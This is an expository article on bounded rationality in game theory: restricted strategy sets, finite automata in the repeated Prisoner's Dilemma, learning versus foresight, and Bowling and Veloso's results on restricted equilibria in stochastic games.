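# Bounded rationality in agent models: limited strategy sets, learning from history and the absence of foresight

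## What full rationality assumes and what a bounded agent model drops

Bounded rationality is the idea that people, firms and other decision-makers choose with limited knowledge, memory and ability to calculate, and that a theory of their choices should include those limits. The American social scientist Herbert Simon introduced it in the 1950s. It matters in game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do, because standard game theory assumes that players can use any strategy, however complex, hold correct beliefs about one another, and plan to the end of the game. Models of boundedly rational agents relax these assumptions by having agents choose from a short list of strategies, learn from what has already happened, or look only a little way ahead. A modeller can impose any of these limits without the others.

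### The fully rational benchmark

Two small games are enough to show what the standard theory requires. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or to defect. Rubinstein (2021), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*, gives the game these payoffs:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| You defect | 4 | 1 |

Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does (4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the other defects), but if both defect, each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would get if both cooperated.

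The second game is a coordination game. Both players earn 2 if both choose action s1, both earn 1 if both choose s2, and neither earns anything if their choices differ. An agent who believes a fraction p of the others will choose s1 expects to earn 2p on average from s1 and 1 − p from s2, so s1 is the better choice when p is above one third.

A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others. The Prisoner's Dilemma, played once, has a single equilibrium, in which both players defect. The coordination game has three equilibria. Both players choose s1, both choose s2, or each chooses s1 with probability one third, which leaves the other indifferent between the two strategies.

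Repeating a game demands much more of a player. A strategy is now a rule that fixes the player's move after every history they might observe, including histories that will never occur. In a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, a strategy must specify a move for each of 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 possible records of the opponent's past moves, so there are 2^1023 strategies, a number with 308 digits. The fully rational player picks the best of them, given a correct belief about which one the opponent has picked. Mailath (1998), in *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?*, describes noncooperative game theory as resting on "two heroic assumptions": maximisation, meaning that each agent understands the world and chooses optimally, and consistency, meaning that each agent's expectations about the others are correct.

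Maximisation includes planning to the end, which produces the theory's sharpest predictions. Players use backward induction, solving the last round first, then the one before it, and so on back to the start. In a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, both players defect in round ten because no later round depends on it. Nothing they do in round nine can change that, so they defect in round nine too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the players finish with 10 points each when they could have had 30 each by cooperating.

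The centipede game, in which two players take turns either ending the game or letting it continue, makes it easier to see how much this requires of people. In Mailath's short version, the first player can stop immediately, which gives the first player 10 and the second 0. Otherwise, the second player can stop, for payoffs of 9 and 100. If the second player continues, the first can either stop, for 1,000 and 99, or continue, for 999 and 10,000. The first player would stop at this last move, because 1,000 beats 999. The second player should therefore stop just before it, because 100 beats 99, and so the first player should stop immediately, because 10 beats 9. But this conclusion holds only if the first player is nearly certain that the second would stop. If there is even a 1 in 990 chance that the second player would continue, the first does better on average by continuing too. Mailath reports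 that many researchers accept the prediction for a two-move game but lose confidence in it as the game gets longer, although the logic is the same.

The benchmark is also far less definite when the game has no last round. Rubinstein considers an infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which players care about their long-run average payoff. He notes that a Nash equilibrium can produce any average of the four payoff pairs with rational-number weights, as long as each player gets at least 1. The players sustain such an outcome by threatening to defect forever after any deviation. So a claim that bounded agents "cooperate more than rational ones" means little unless the modeller says how long the game lasts and whether the players know it.

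### Three restrictions, one at a time

Suppose an opponent cooperates in the first of ten rounds and then copies the other player's previous move. A fully rational player who knows this cooperates for nine rounds, earning 3 in each, and defects in the tenth, when the opponent can no longer retaliate, earning 4 for a total of 31. Three other agents face the same opponent, and each lacks only one thing that the fully rational player has.

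The first agent has a strategy set limited to always cooperating, always defecting, or copying, but it knows its opponent's rule and calculates the ten-round total for each of its three strategies. The second can use any strategy and plans to the end, but it has to learn about opponents from past matches. It has met only opponents who defected in every round, so it expects another, and it revises its beliefs only between matches. The third is myopic. It can use any strategy and knows how the copier works, but it considers only the current round's payoff when it chooses.

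| Agent | What it lacks | What it does | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | nothing | cooperates nine times, then defects | 31 |
| Restricted strategy set | any rule that counts rounds | cooperates throughout | 30 |
| Learner | a correct belief | defects throughout | 13 |
| Myopic | any concern for later rounds | defects throughout | 13 |

An observer who saw only the moves could not tell the learner from the myopic agent. But if the learner is told the truth about its opponent, it earns 31, whereas the myopic agent already knows the truth and keeps defecting. The restricted agent loses only one point here because of its limit, and the limit can be a large advantage when both players share it. Two agents confined to those three rules can both copy, and neither can gain by switching to another rule on the list. They then earn 30 each, compared with 10 each under backward induction.

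Most models combine the restrictions, so it takes some care to tell which one produces the result. Evolutionary game theory, for example, studies how successful behaviour spreads through a population, and Mailath describes its agents as naive in two senses. They do not see that their own behaviour may affect how opponents play later (a lack of foresight), and they do not allow for their opponents adjusting too (a limit on how they learn).

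A pricing model that Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published in 2003 shows how to separate the effects. In Rubinstein's account, two buyers decide each morning whether to make a trip that costs them 3, before they know the day's price. The service is worth 6 to the first buyer and 4 to the second. Both are myopic, and both predict the price from what has followed the most recent prices in the past, but the first can take in only the last three prices and the second can take in four. The seller posts a repeating cycle of sixteen prices, all of them 5 or 1, ordered so that the last four prices determine the next one, but after any three prices 5 and 1 are equally likely. The second buyer therefore comes only on the cheap days. The first sees no pattern, expects 3 on average, and comes every day. The seller makes an average of 3.5 a day, against at most 3 from any constant price. Foresight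 would not help the buyers, because the seller's prices do not respond to anything they do, so the seller's gain comes from the difference in their memory and not from their myopia.

### What counts as bounded rationality

The field's founders disagreed about what should replace the assumptions of full rationality. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon noted that the classical theory requires a definite payoff for every possible outcome, a complete ranking of those payoffs, and known outcomes or at least known probabilities. He saw no evidence that people perform such computations in situations of any complexity. His replacement, which he later called satisficing, uses an aspiration level to divide outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory. The agent looks for an option whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory and takes it. Simon gives the example of a person selling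 a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller must answer each before seeing the next, so the seller may accept $16,000 without knowing that a later buyer would offer $25,000.

Limiting the search can greatly reduce the effort of choosing. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game allow about 10^24 legal continuations, and that he could cut the lines to examine to fewer than 100 by searching only for clearly won positions. In the same paper, an agent chooses from a "considered" subset of the options open to it, an early form of the restricted strategy set.

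Two decades later, Simon's *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976) drew the distinction that most of the later argument uses. Behaviour is substantively rational when it suits the agent's goals under the given conditions, so the right answer depends only on the goals and the environment. For example, a computer can find the cheapest diet that meets a list of nutritional requirements without any psychological theory. Behaviour is procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation, so a theory of it has to describe the deliberation. Simon illustrates the difference with an experiment in which people predict a random sequence of 70% X's and 30% O's. Always guessing X would be right 70% of the time, but people look for a pattern and guess X about as often as it appears, which makes them right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The procedural account explains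 why they get 58%, whereas a substantive theory can record only that they fell short. Barros, in *Herbert A. Simon and the concept of rationality*, argues that Simon used "bounded rationality" mainly as a term of criticism and that "procedural rationality" better summarises his own view.

Rubinstein turns this into a test for models. If the agents violate a requirement of rationality and the modeller specifies no reasoning procedure that accounts for the violation, the result is "a bad model rather than a model of bounded rationality". One of his examples, from work with Martin Osborne, is an election with candidates on the left, in the centre and on the right. Each voter asks two acquaintances how they intend to vote. If both name the same candidate, the voter considers the race decided and votes sincerely. If they name different candidates, the voter picks the preferred one of those two.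 When the three camps make up 40%, 20% and 40% of the electorate, voting intentions settle at roughly 30.5%, 39% and 30.5%, so the centre candidate wins despite having the smallest camp. This result comes from how the voters reason, and assuming that they "sometimes make mistakes" would not produce it.

The sharper dispute concerns optimisation. Many economists, following George Stigler's work on search in the early 1960s, see bounded rationality as ordinary rationality with more constraints. They treat limits as costs and let the agent optimise with those costs included. For example, if the house seller's offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and waiting for each further offer costs $200, one more draw brings a seller holding an offer of r an expected gain of (20,000 − r)²/20,000 before the waiting cost. That gain equals $200 when r is $18,000, so the optimal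 policy is to accept the first offer above $18,000. This policy looks exactly like satisficing.

Reinhard Selten, a German economist who shared the 1994 Nobel prize with John Nash for work on equilibrium, rejected that reading. Gigerenzer and Selten (2002), in *Bounded Rationality*, present it as neither optimisation under constraints nor the study of people's reasoning errors. The house example shows why: the optimising seller needs to know the distribution of offers and the cost of waiting, and then has to solve a harder problem than the original one. Simon's seller needs only a price to aim at and some willingness to revise it. Selten (2011), in *Reaching Good Decisions without Utility and Probability Judgements*, adds a computational argument. Checking whether a large body of preferences or probability judgements is consistent is an NP-complete problem, one of a class for which nobody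 has a method that stays fast as the problem grows. He concludes that people cannot be the consistent optimisers of standard theory. (Strictly, nobody has proved that a fast method is impossible, but his conclusion about human beings hardly depends on that.)

Selten's alternative is aspiration adaptation. A manager has several goals, such as profit and market share, and sets a target for each, with no formula for trading one against the other. If the current targets are feasible, the manager raises the most urgent one by a step, or the next most urgent if that isn't feasible, and stops when no target can be raised. If the current targets are not feasible, the manager lowers one. Selten and his colleagues tested this on people running a simulated monopoly for fifty periods. Participants tracked more than one goal 92% of the time, and the most successful participant earned over 94% of the profit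 that full optimisation would have produced. Because this is one person's result, it proves only that a non-optimising method can come close to the optimum.

Some models meet one of these criteria but not another. One model that Rubinstein counts as bounded rationality is a repeated game whose players maximise their average payoff and, among equally good strategies, prefer the simplest. He measures simplicity by writing strategies as finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of internal states. Because the players optimise, the model does not count as bounded rationality by Selten's standard. Neither does any model in which an agent finds the best response within a restricted strategy set, as the agent that earned 30 against the copier did. Such models can show the effect of limiting strategies, but they do not explain how an agent with limited powers would find the best strategy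 on its list.

In a review of Rubinstein's 1998 book *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, Friedman similarly asked how limited people could cope with bounded models, which tend to be more complicated than the ones they replace. Rubinstein suggested that the bounds apply to everyday routines, which people select with great care. Friedman found it more plausible that routines emerge by learning or evolution. Simon had a more basic complaint, which Rubinstein printed in the book: "At the moment we don't need more models; we need evidence". Selten, in *Some Remarks on Bounded Rationality* (1990), also wanted a theory built on experiments. Rubinstein does not think the purpose of economic theory is to predict. He sees a model as close to a story, useful for clarifying concepts. But anyone who wants to forecast how real agents will behave needs the evidence Simon and Selten called for, whichever kind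 of model they build.

### Why equilibrium has two defences

Nash equilibrium remains the usual standard of comparison even though real agents fall far short of full rationality. It has two different justifications, which *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* calls the high-rationality and low-rationality roads. On the high road, players reason to equilibrium from what they know about the game and about each other's rationality. Mailath finds this unconvincing because the best arguments of this type assume that everyone knows every player's conjectures about the others, which is hardly weaker than assuming equilibrium outright.

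The low road goes back to Nash's 1950 thesis, which described large populations whose members need not understand the game or reason about it at length, but accumulate experience of which strategies do well. In the coordination game, if 40% of a population uses s1, s1 earns an average payoff of 0.8 against 0.6 for s2, so it spreads. At 30%, it earns 0.6 against 0.7 and dies out. In both cases the population reaches an equilibrium without anyone having worked it out. Which equilibrium it reaches depends on its starting point, a choice that the definition of equilibrium leaves open.

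Mailath considers learning the best available justification for Nash equilibrium, with two reservations. The justification suits large populations, because members of a small group would notice their own influence on the others. It also lends little support to backward induction, so evidence that agents learn to play a Nash equilibrium is not evidence that they will behave as if they had planned to the end of the game.

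## Choosing which strategies the agents may use

In a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, each player has 2^1023 strategies. Neyman points out in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that for a hundred rounds, writing down the number of strategies would take more digits than there are letters in all the world's books. A model of limited agents needs a much smaller set. Modellers usually get one by naming a few rules, by allowing every lookup table over the last few rounds, by allowing every finite automaton up to a certain size, or by deducting from an agent's payoff for each state in its automaton. The choice can decide the result, since even seemingly similar restrictions, such as a cap on states and a tiny deduction for each state, can lead to opposite conclusions about whether two agents cooperate.

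### Short lists of named rules

A typical list of strategies contains always defect, always cooperate, tit for tat (cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move) and win-stay lose-shift (repeat your last move if it earned 3 or 4, change it if it earned 0 or 1). The modeller can calculate by hand what each strategy earns against each of the others and trace any outcome to a particular strategy.

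The weakness is that the choice of strategies may already determine the result. In the earlier ten-round example, two players limited to always defect, always cooperate and tit for tat could cooperate throughout. Once the list also includes a rule that plays tit for tat for nine rounds and then defects, mutual tit for tat is no longer an equilibrium. Two players using the new rule earn 28 each, but a rule that starts defecting in round nine would earn 29 against it, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. The original three-rule model supports cooperation only because it leaves out every rule that counts rounds. Leaving them out may be reasonable if the agents cannot count, but it is then better to state that limit and include every strategy that respects it.

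### Lookup tables over recent rounds

A modeller can limit the agents' memory by writing each strategy as a lookup table that gives a move for every possible record of the last m rounds. If the record holds only the opponent's moves, each round has two possible outcomes, so there are 2^m records and 2^(2^m) tables. With m = 1, the four tables are always cooperate, always defect, tit for tat and its reverse. Win-stay lose-shift is missing because it cooperates exactly when both players made the same move in the last round, so an agent using it must also know its own last move. Recording both players' moves gives four outcomes a round and many more tables.

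| m or n | Tables over the opponent's last m moves | Tables over both players' last m moves | Automata with n states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 16 | 2 |
| 2 | 16 | 65,536 | 64 |
| 3 | 256 | about 1.8 × 10^19 | 5,832 |
| 4 | 65,536 | about 1.2 × 10^77 | 1,048,576 |

Tables are attractive because they include every strategy within the memory limit, and that limit is a single number the modeller can vary. But as the limit rises, the modeller soon can no longer check every pairing. Playing every table based on the opponent's last three moves against every other takes about 65,000 matches, and with four moves it takes more than four billion.

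A table also doesn't specify what to do in the first m rounds, when the record is incomplete. Neyman solves this by starting each agent with an invented record. The choice of record can greatly affect payoffs. If one tit-for-tat player starts from a record of cooperation and the other from a record of defection, they take turns defecting forever and average 2 a round instead of 3.

### Finite automata

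A finite automaton has a set of states, one of which is the starting state. Each state specifies a move, and a transition rule gives the next state for each move the opponent might make. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, there are 2^n ways to assign moves to n states and n^(2n) ways to choose the transitions. The last column of the table is the product of these two numbers. Many of these machines play the same strategy, and the 64 two-state machines produce only 26 different strategies. For example, every machine that defects in both states is equivalent to always defect.

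Rubinstein's *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1986) gives the number of states an automaton needs to play some familiar strategies. Always cooperate needs one state. Tit for tat needs two, as does grim trigger, which cooperates until the opponent defects and then defects forever. A strategy that answers a defection with three rounds of defection and then returns to cooperation needs four. Neyman shows that, in general, the smallest automaton for a strategy has one state for each different way the strategy might continue from some point in the game, so its size measures how many situations an agent has to tell apart.

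Automata have an advantage over tables because they let an agent remember an old fact if it matters. For example, an automaton with three states can forgive the opponent's first defection and answer the second by defecting forever. No table can reproduce this strategy, however long its memory, because the first defection eventually drops out of the record, and a second defection then looks like a first. Ben-Porath (1991), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, makes the general point that people who can handle only a little information can often still choose which information to keep. An automaton with 4^m states can also carry out any table over both players' last m moves, so tables allow no strategies that automata can't carry out.

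Rubinstein found that requiring players to use finite automata does not narrow the very wide range of equilibrium payoffs in an infinitely repeated game if the automata can be as large as the players like. To narrow it, the modeller also has to penalise larger automata or limit their size.

### A price on every state

Rubinstein's machine game puts the smallest possible penalty on complex strategies. Each player picks an automaton to play the infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and prefers one with fewer states only when the average payoffs are equal.

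Suppose both players choose grim trigger. They cooperate in every round and average 3, and no machine of any size can average more against grim trigger. But neither machine ever enters its defecting state. A player who deletes that state is left with always cooperate, which the player prefers because it still averages 3 and has one state instead of two. The other player can then defect without being punished, and can switch to always defect, which averages 4 and also has one state. The cooperator's best reply is to defect as well, and both end up with 1. A pair of tit-for-tat machines fails in the same way, because they never use their defecting states either.

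Cooperation survives if the players have a use for the threat. Rubinstein describes a machine with two states, which he calls Showoff and Cooperative. It starts in Showoff, where it defects until the opponent defects too, and then moves to Cooperative. There it cooperates, but it returns to Showoff if the opponent defects. Two such machines both defect in round one and cooperate from then on. The table below shows what different machines earn against this machine.

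| Machine playing against Showoff–Cooperative | States | Payoffs in rounds 1 to 4 | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same machine | 2 | 1, 3, 3, 3 | 3 |
| Always defect | 1 | 1, 4, 1, 4 | 5/2 |
| Always cooperate | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

Both one-state machines earn less, so neither player wants to save a state. A larger machine cannot do better. Defecting against a cooperating opponent earns 4, but the opponent then defects until the player has defected again, and that round earns only 1. Defecting therefore earns at best 5 over two rounds, compared with 6 from cooperating.

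The transitions are the same as those of win-stay lose-shift, so the opening defection makes the difference. If both machines started in Cooperative, they would never enter Showoff, and the pair would unravel as grim trigger does.

In a second stable arrangement, the players take turns defecting. Each machine has a defecting state and a cooperating state, and the players start in opposite states, so each alternates between payoffs of 4 and 0 and averages 2. A player whose opponent is due to cooperate keeps defecting until the opponent does. This threat requires no extra state because the players already use the defecting state every other round.

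Whether full cooperation survives depends on when players can simplify their machines. In his 1986 paper, Rubinstein required that neither player should want to change machine at any stage of the game. The players do not need Showoff after round one, so they drop it and can no longer sustain full cooperation. The remaining outcomes are permanent mutual defection and cycles in which one player cooperates while the other defects, with each player's payoff averaging more than 1. Rubinstein compares the loss of Showoff to the decay of institutions and skills that nobody uses regularly.

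In *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, Abreu and Rubinstein (1988) returned to having players choose their machines once, at the start, and allowed any preferences that rise with payoff and fall with complexity. In equilibrium, the two machines have equally many states, and the players always change their moves at the same time. To see why, suppose that player 1 cooperates in two successive rounds while player 2 cooperates and then defects. Player 1 is using separate states for the two rounds only to keep count, and could save one by responding to player 2's switch instead. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players must therefore either always make the same move as each other or always make opposite moves. In what Abreu and Rubinstein call a "striking discontinuity", complexity costs reduce the possible equilibrium payoffs from a two-dimensional region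 to points on two crossing lines, even when the costs are negligible compared with the payoffs.

This sensitivity is a reason for caution, because a grim-trigger player who deletes the punishment state gains almost nothing and ignores what the opponent might do next. Chen (2010) proposes a different equilibrium, in which players do not simplify their strategies when this would give the opponent a reason to deviate. Under that rule, grim-trigger players keep their punishment states. The rule makes sense if opponents can discover a simplification and respond to it, but otherwise players have no reason to follow it.

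### A cap on states

With a cap on the number of states, a machine within the limit is not penalized for idle states, so players can keep threats they never carry out. However, the cap can leave a machine with too few states to count the rounds.

In the ten-round game, suppose each player can use at most nine states and both choose tit for tat. A player can beat 30 points only by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the last. Because the opponent cooperates in each of the first nine rounds, its moves don't show which round it is, so the player's machine has to count the rounds itself, which takes ten states. Mutual tit for tat is therefore a restricted equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by switching to another strategy in the restricted set. *Rationality and Complexity*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Illinois, states more generally that tit for tat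 is an equilibrium of the n-round game whenever machines must have at least two states and fewer than n.

Neyman (1985), in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, proved that cooperation remains possible even when the machines have many more states than the game has rounds. For any whole number k and a large enough number of rounds T, there is an equilibrium in which each player's average payoff is within 1/k of full cooperation, provided the caps on both players' numbers of states lie between T^(1/k) and T^k. With k = 3 and a sufficiently long game, for example, each player could have as many as T³ states.

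Such machines have enough states to count to T, so the equilibrium has to use up those states on another task. The players begin by using their moves to exchange randomly chosen messages. They then cooperate for most of the game, but in the version on the Illinois slides they must also periodically prove that they still remember both messages, and they defect from then on if the opponent gets one wrong. As a rough example, suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds, machines are capped at a million states, and each message is ten moves long, which allows 1,024 possible messages. A machine that kept a full count of the rounds for every possible message would need about 1,024 × 1,000 states, which is over the cap. A machine that kept count for only some messages would fail the memory test on others, and lose far more than the point or so it could gain by defecting at the end.

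Neyman shows that the effect disappears when the caps grow exponentially with the length of the game. The equilibrium payoffs are then the same as for unrestricted players, so both players defect throughout. His later paper, *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, extends the positive result to two-player games in general and shows that it is enough for one of the two caps to grow more slowly than exponentially.

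These results only show what is possible. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium under any cap on the number of states, since always defecting needs only one state and is the best reply to itself. The explanation also works poorly for short games. Most people can count to ten, so if they cooperate in a ten-round experiment, the reason is probably something else, such as not looking ahead to the last round.

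### What a larger machine is worth

Ben-Porath (1993), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, studied whether a player allowed a larger machine than the opponent wins in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In matching pennies, each player chooses heads or tails, and player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ. Unrestricted players choose at random and break even. In the restricted game, player 1 is limited to n states and player 2 to a larger number m, and each can pick a machine at random (without randomisation, such games usually have no equilibrium).

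If player 2 can use enough more states than player 1, player 2 can choose a machine that identifies player 1's machine and wins every round from then on. The construction in Ben-Porath's 1991 working paper needs at most n times as many states as there are possible n-state machines. The upper limit is therefore 128 states against a two-state machine, 17,496 against a three-state machine and about 4.2 million against a four-state machine.

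The main theorem is that if m grows only as a power of n, such as n² or n¹⁰, player 2's gain shrinks to zero as both machines get larger. Player 1 can defend by drawing n moves at random and repeating them in a cycle, which takes n states. Player 2's machine starts each cycle in one of its m states, so it has only m ways of responding to the whole sequence, and each is very unlikely to beat a random sequence by much. For example, if player 1 repeats a random cycle of 1,000 moves, then by a standard probability bound, the chance that a million-state machine averages more than 0.2 a round is at most about one in 500. To win consistently, player 2 needs a machine whose size grows exponentially with n. Neyman shows that any growth rate above 2^n is enough in this game.

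In Piccione and Rubinstein's pricing model, by contrast, one extra round of memory allowed one buyer to predict every price. The seller set the sequence of prices and wanted that buyer to find the pattern, whereas player 1 in matching pennies randomises to be unpredictable. Giving one agent somewhat more memory than another therefore does not guarantee that it will do better. Much depends on whether the weaker agent can randomise and whether someone else controls the pattern.

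### What the number of states leaves out

The obvious objection to all these models is that the number of states measures how hard a strategy is to carry out, but not how hard it is to find. Rubinstein excluded the effort of finding the best rule in 1986. Ben-Porath also separates the complexity of a strategy from the complexity of choosing it, and suggests thinking of players with unlimited abilities who have to act through limited devices. This describes a company writing a procedure for its sales staff quite well, but not a person who has to think of a strategy and also remember where they are in it.

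The difficulty of finding a best response depends on what the agent knows. Gilboa (1988), in *The Complexity of Computing Best-Response Automata in Repeated Games*, assumed that the agent knows exactly which machines its opponents use. The problem is then relatively easy, because the time needed grows only as a power of the problem's size if the number of players is fixed. Ben-Porath (1990), in *The complexity of computing a best response automaton in repeated games*, found that the problem becomes hard even with two players if the agent is unsure which machine it faces. An agent facing one of five possible ten-state machines may have to track which state each would be in. This allows up to 10^5 combinations, and each additional possible ten-state machine multiplies that number by ten. If the number of possible machines is fixed in advance, the problem is technically easy again, but the calculation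 can still be far too large for a person.

*Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines* (Chen, Tang and Wang, 2017) replaces automata with Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a general computer, and limits their running time or memory. These limits make the execution of strategies more realistic without making it easier to find a best response, which is NP-complete when the opposing strategy's running time is at most a power of the number of rounds.

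The state count also leaves out the work of running the transitions, as Rubinstein acknowledged. Including that work can overturn the main result of the machine game. Against the Showoff–Cooperative machine, a player could use a machine that defects once and then cooperates forever, whatever the opponent does. It has two states and averages 3, like the original, but its user no longer has to watch the opponent. If watching takes even a little effort, the player will switch to it. The opponent can then defect in every round without punishment, and cooperation breaks down. If a conclusion depends on agents finding states burdensome and transitions effortless, it needs some evidence that they do.

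In *What Makes a Rule Complex?*, Oprea (2020) paid participants to carry out a series of rules, then measured how much they would pay to avoid carrying them out again. They would give up substantial amounts. The amount depended on the rule's structure, but also on their experience with it, how Oprea presented it and whether they carried it out mentally or physically, none of which a count of the rule's states captures.

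*Complexity and Procedural Choice* (Banovetz and Oprea, 2023) comes closer to separating the difficulty of tracking states from the difficulty of finding a good rule. Participants chose repeatedly between options with uncertain rewards, and the best procedure was moderately complex. Most used simpler procedures with fewer states, which often earned less. When a computer tracked past events for them, they switched to the most complex rules, which were optimal. So these participants could find the best rule, but having to track the states themselves had kept them from using it. However, the tasks were simple and had no opponent, so the experiment does not show how well people would search for a strategy against someone whose rule they did not know.

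## Checking whether limited agents still have an equilibrium

Agents whose strategies have been restricted won't necessarily settle into a stable pattern. Bowling and Veloso (2004), in *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents*, point out that if agents who learn to best respond ever stop changing, each must be playing a best response to the others, so they have reached an equilibrium. If the restriction removes every equilibrium, such agents never settle, however long the simulation runs. They may also fail to settle when an equilibrium exists, since even unrestricted learners can circle one forever.

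### Defining equilibrium for limited agents

Bowling and Veloso work with stochastic games, in which play moves between states. Each state has its own payoff table, and the players' actions can affect which state comes next. A game like rock-paper-scissors is a stochastic game with one state. A policy is a strategy that sets the probability of each action based only on the current state.

A restricted policy space is any non-empty, compact subset of a player's policies, where compact means that the set includes its own limits. Without this condition, a player might have no best response. For example, if an agent must play Rock with a probability below one half and more Rock is always better, then every permitted strategy is worse than some other permitted one. In a restricted equilibrium, each player uses the best policy in their restricted set, given what the others do.

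Some limits are easy to handle. If a robot's broken motor makes one action useless, the robot is in effect playing a stochastic game without that action. That game has an equilibrium if the players discount future payoffs, meaning that a payoff counts for less the later it arrives. Limits are harder to handle when they link an agent's behaviour in different states, such as when it can't tell two states apart.

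### Games with one state

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win scores 1, a loss scores -1 and a tie scores 0. If both players must choose a single action and stick to it, there is no restricted equilibrium. Whatever actions they choose, at least one player ties or loses and could win by switching. Q-learning, a common method in which an agent estimates the value of each action and picks the one with the highest estimate, is limited to such deterministic play, so two Q-learners cannot settle in this game.

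A Nash equilibrium of the full game remains an equilibrium if every player's restricted set still contains their equilibrium strategy, because a restriction can only remove possible deviations. Removing deviations can also create new equilibria, as when the cap of nine states made mutual tit for tat an equilibrium.

For games with one state, Bowling and Veloso prove that a restricted equilibrium exists whenever every player's strategy set is convex, meaning it contains all mixtures of its members. The three fixed actions in rock-paper-scissors are not a convex set, because an even mixture of Rock and Paper is not one of them. Convexity is enough because, when the other players' strategies are fixed, the payoff from a mixture is the weighted average of the payoffs from its parts, so any mixture of two best responses is also a best response.

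Suppose the column player must play Paper exactly half the time, but can divide the other half between Rock and Scissors. This set is convex, but it excludes the game's only Nash equilibrium, in which both players choose each action with probability one third. If the column player plays Rock with probability r and Scissors with probability 1/2 − r, the row player's average payoffs are:

| Row player's action | Average payoff | At r = 1/3 |
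|---|---|---|
| Rock | −r | −1/3 |
| Paper | 2r − 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Scissors | 1/2 − r | 1/6 |

The column player wants the highest of these payoffs to be as low as possible. As r rises, Paper earns more and Scissors earns less, so the best choice is r = 1/3, where their payoffs are equal. The column player therefore plays Rock 1/3 of the time, Paper 1/2 and Scissors 1/6.

The row player never plays Rock, and must mix Paper and Scissors so that the column player has no reason to change r. If the row player plays Paper with probability p, the column player earns 1 − 2p from Rock and p from Scissors. These are equal at p = 1/3, so the row player plays Paper 1/3 of the time and Scissors 2/3. The column player loses 1/6 a round on average, but would break even without the restriction.

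Bowling and Veloso tested whether learning agents would find this equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors. Both players used WoLF-PHC, an algorithm that gradually shifts towards better actions and varies its learning rate because the other player is learning too. Without limits, the players converged to playing each action a third of the time. When one player had to play Paper half the time, they converged to the restricted equilibrium, and the other player's average payoff rose from 0 to 1/6, although it did not know about its opponent's limit.

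The second test was Colonel Blotto, a game in which one player divides four regiments between two battlefields and the other divides three. When the player with four regiments had to place two of them at random, the opponent's average payoff rose from −14/9 to 0. The players also converged much faster than without the limit. Both games have one state and both restricted strategy sets are convex, so the theorem guaranteed that there was an equilibrium for the learners to find.

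The limited player did worse in both tests, but both were zero-sum games, where a restriction can never help the player who has it. A restriction can help in other games, such as Bach or Stravinsky, where two players want to attend the same concert but prefer different ones. If the row player can only go to their favourite, the column player's best response is to go there too, so the row player gets their preferred outcome.

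### Games with several states

With more than one state, convex strategy sets are no longer enough to guarantee an equilibrium. Bowling and Veloso prove this with a zero-sum game in which the column player begins by choosing L or R. L usually leads to a left-hand state and R to a right-hand state, but with a small probability, say 10%, the game moves to the other one. In the left-hand state, the row player wins 1 if the row player chooses D and the column player chooses R. In the right-hand state, the row player wins 1 if the row player chooses U and the column player chooses L. Both players score 0 otherwise. Play then returns to the start, whatever the outcome.

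A column player who could tell the states apart would always choose L on the left and R on the right, and would never lose. If each player must instead use the same probabilities in every state, the set of allowed policies is convex, because a mixture of two such policies also has the same probabilities everywhere. Under this restriction, a column player who mixes L and R evenly often goes left and then plays R, or goes right and then plays L, and loses 0.25 on average each time through the game. If it always plays L, it loses only when it accidentally ends up on the right and the row player chooses U. Always playing R is similarly safe unless the row player chooses D.

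The column player should therefore stick to one action. But if it always plays L, the row player's best response is U, which makes R better for the column player. The row player then prefers D, which makes L better again, so there is no equilibrium. The row player can guarantee an average payoff of 0.05 by mixing U and D evenly, while the column player cannot guarantee losing less than 0.1. In an ordinary zero-sum game, these two numbers would be equal.

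The usual proof that an equilibrium exists fails here because the set of best responses is not convex, even though the restricted set is. When the row player mixes evenly, always L and always R are both best responses, but no mixture of them is. Bowling and Veloso show that an equilibrium exists whenever the restricted sets and the sets of best responses are both convex. *Convex Markov Games* (2024) proves existence for another class of games, in which the sets of best responses need not be convex but can be shrunk continuously to a single point. A set of two separate policies, such as always L and always R, can't be shrunk this way.

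Under discounting, an equilibrium is guaranteed if each restricted set is convex state by state, meaning that the agent can adjust its probabilities in one state without changing them in any other. The agent then has a policy that is best from every state at once, and mixing two such policies doesn't reduce its payoff from any state. For example, robots moving through a building could follow fixed rules in the corridors and choose freely at the intersections. Bowling and Veloso acknowledge that most of the limits that make learning manageable in large problems do not meet this condition, because they force an agent to treat many states alike. They also found some types of game that need weaker conditions:

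| Type of game | Restricted sets that guarantee an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| One state | Convex |
| Several states, with discounting | Convex state by state |
| Several states, and no player affects which comes next | Convex |
| Several states, one player controls which comes next, with discounting | Convex state by state for that player, convex for the others |
| All players receive the same payoff | Any non-empty, compact set |

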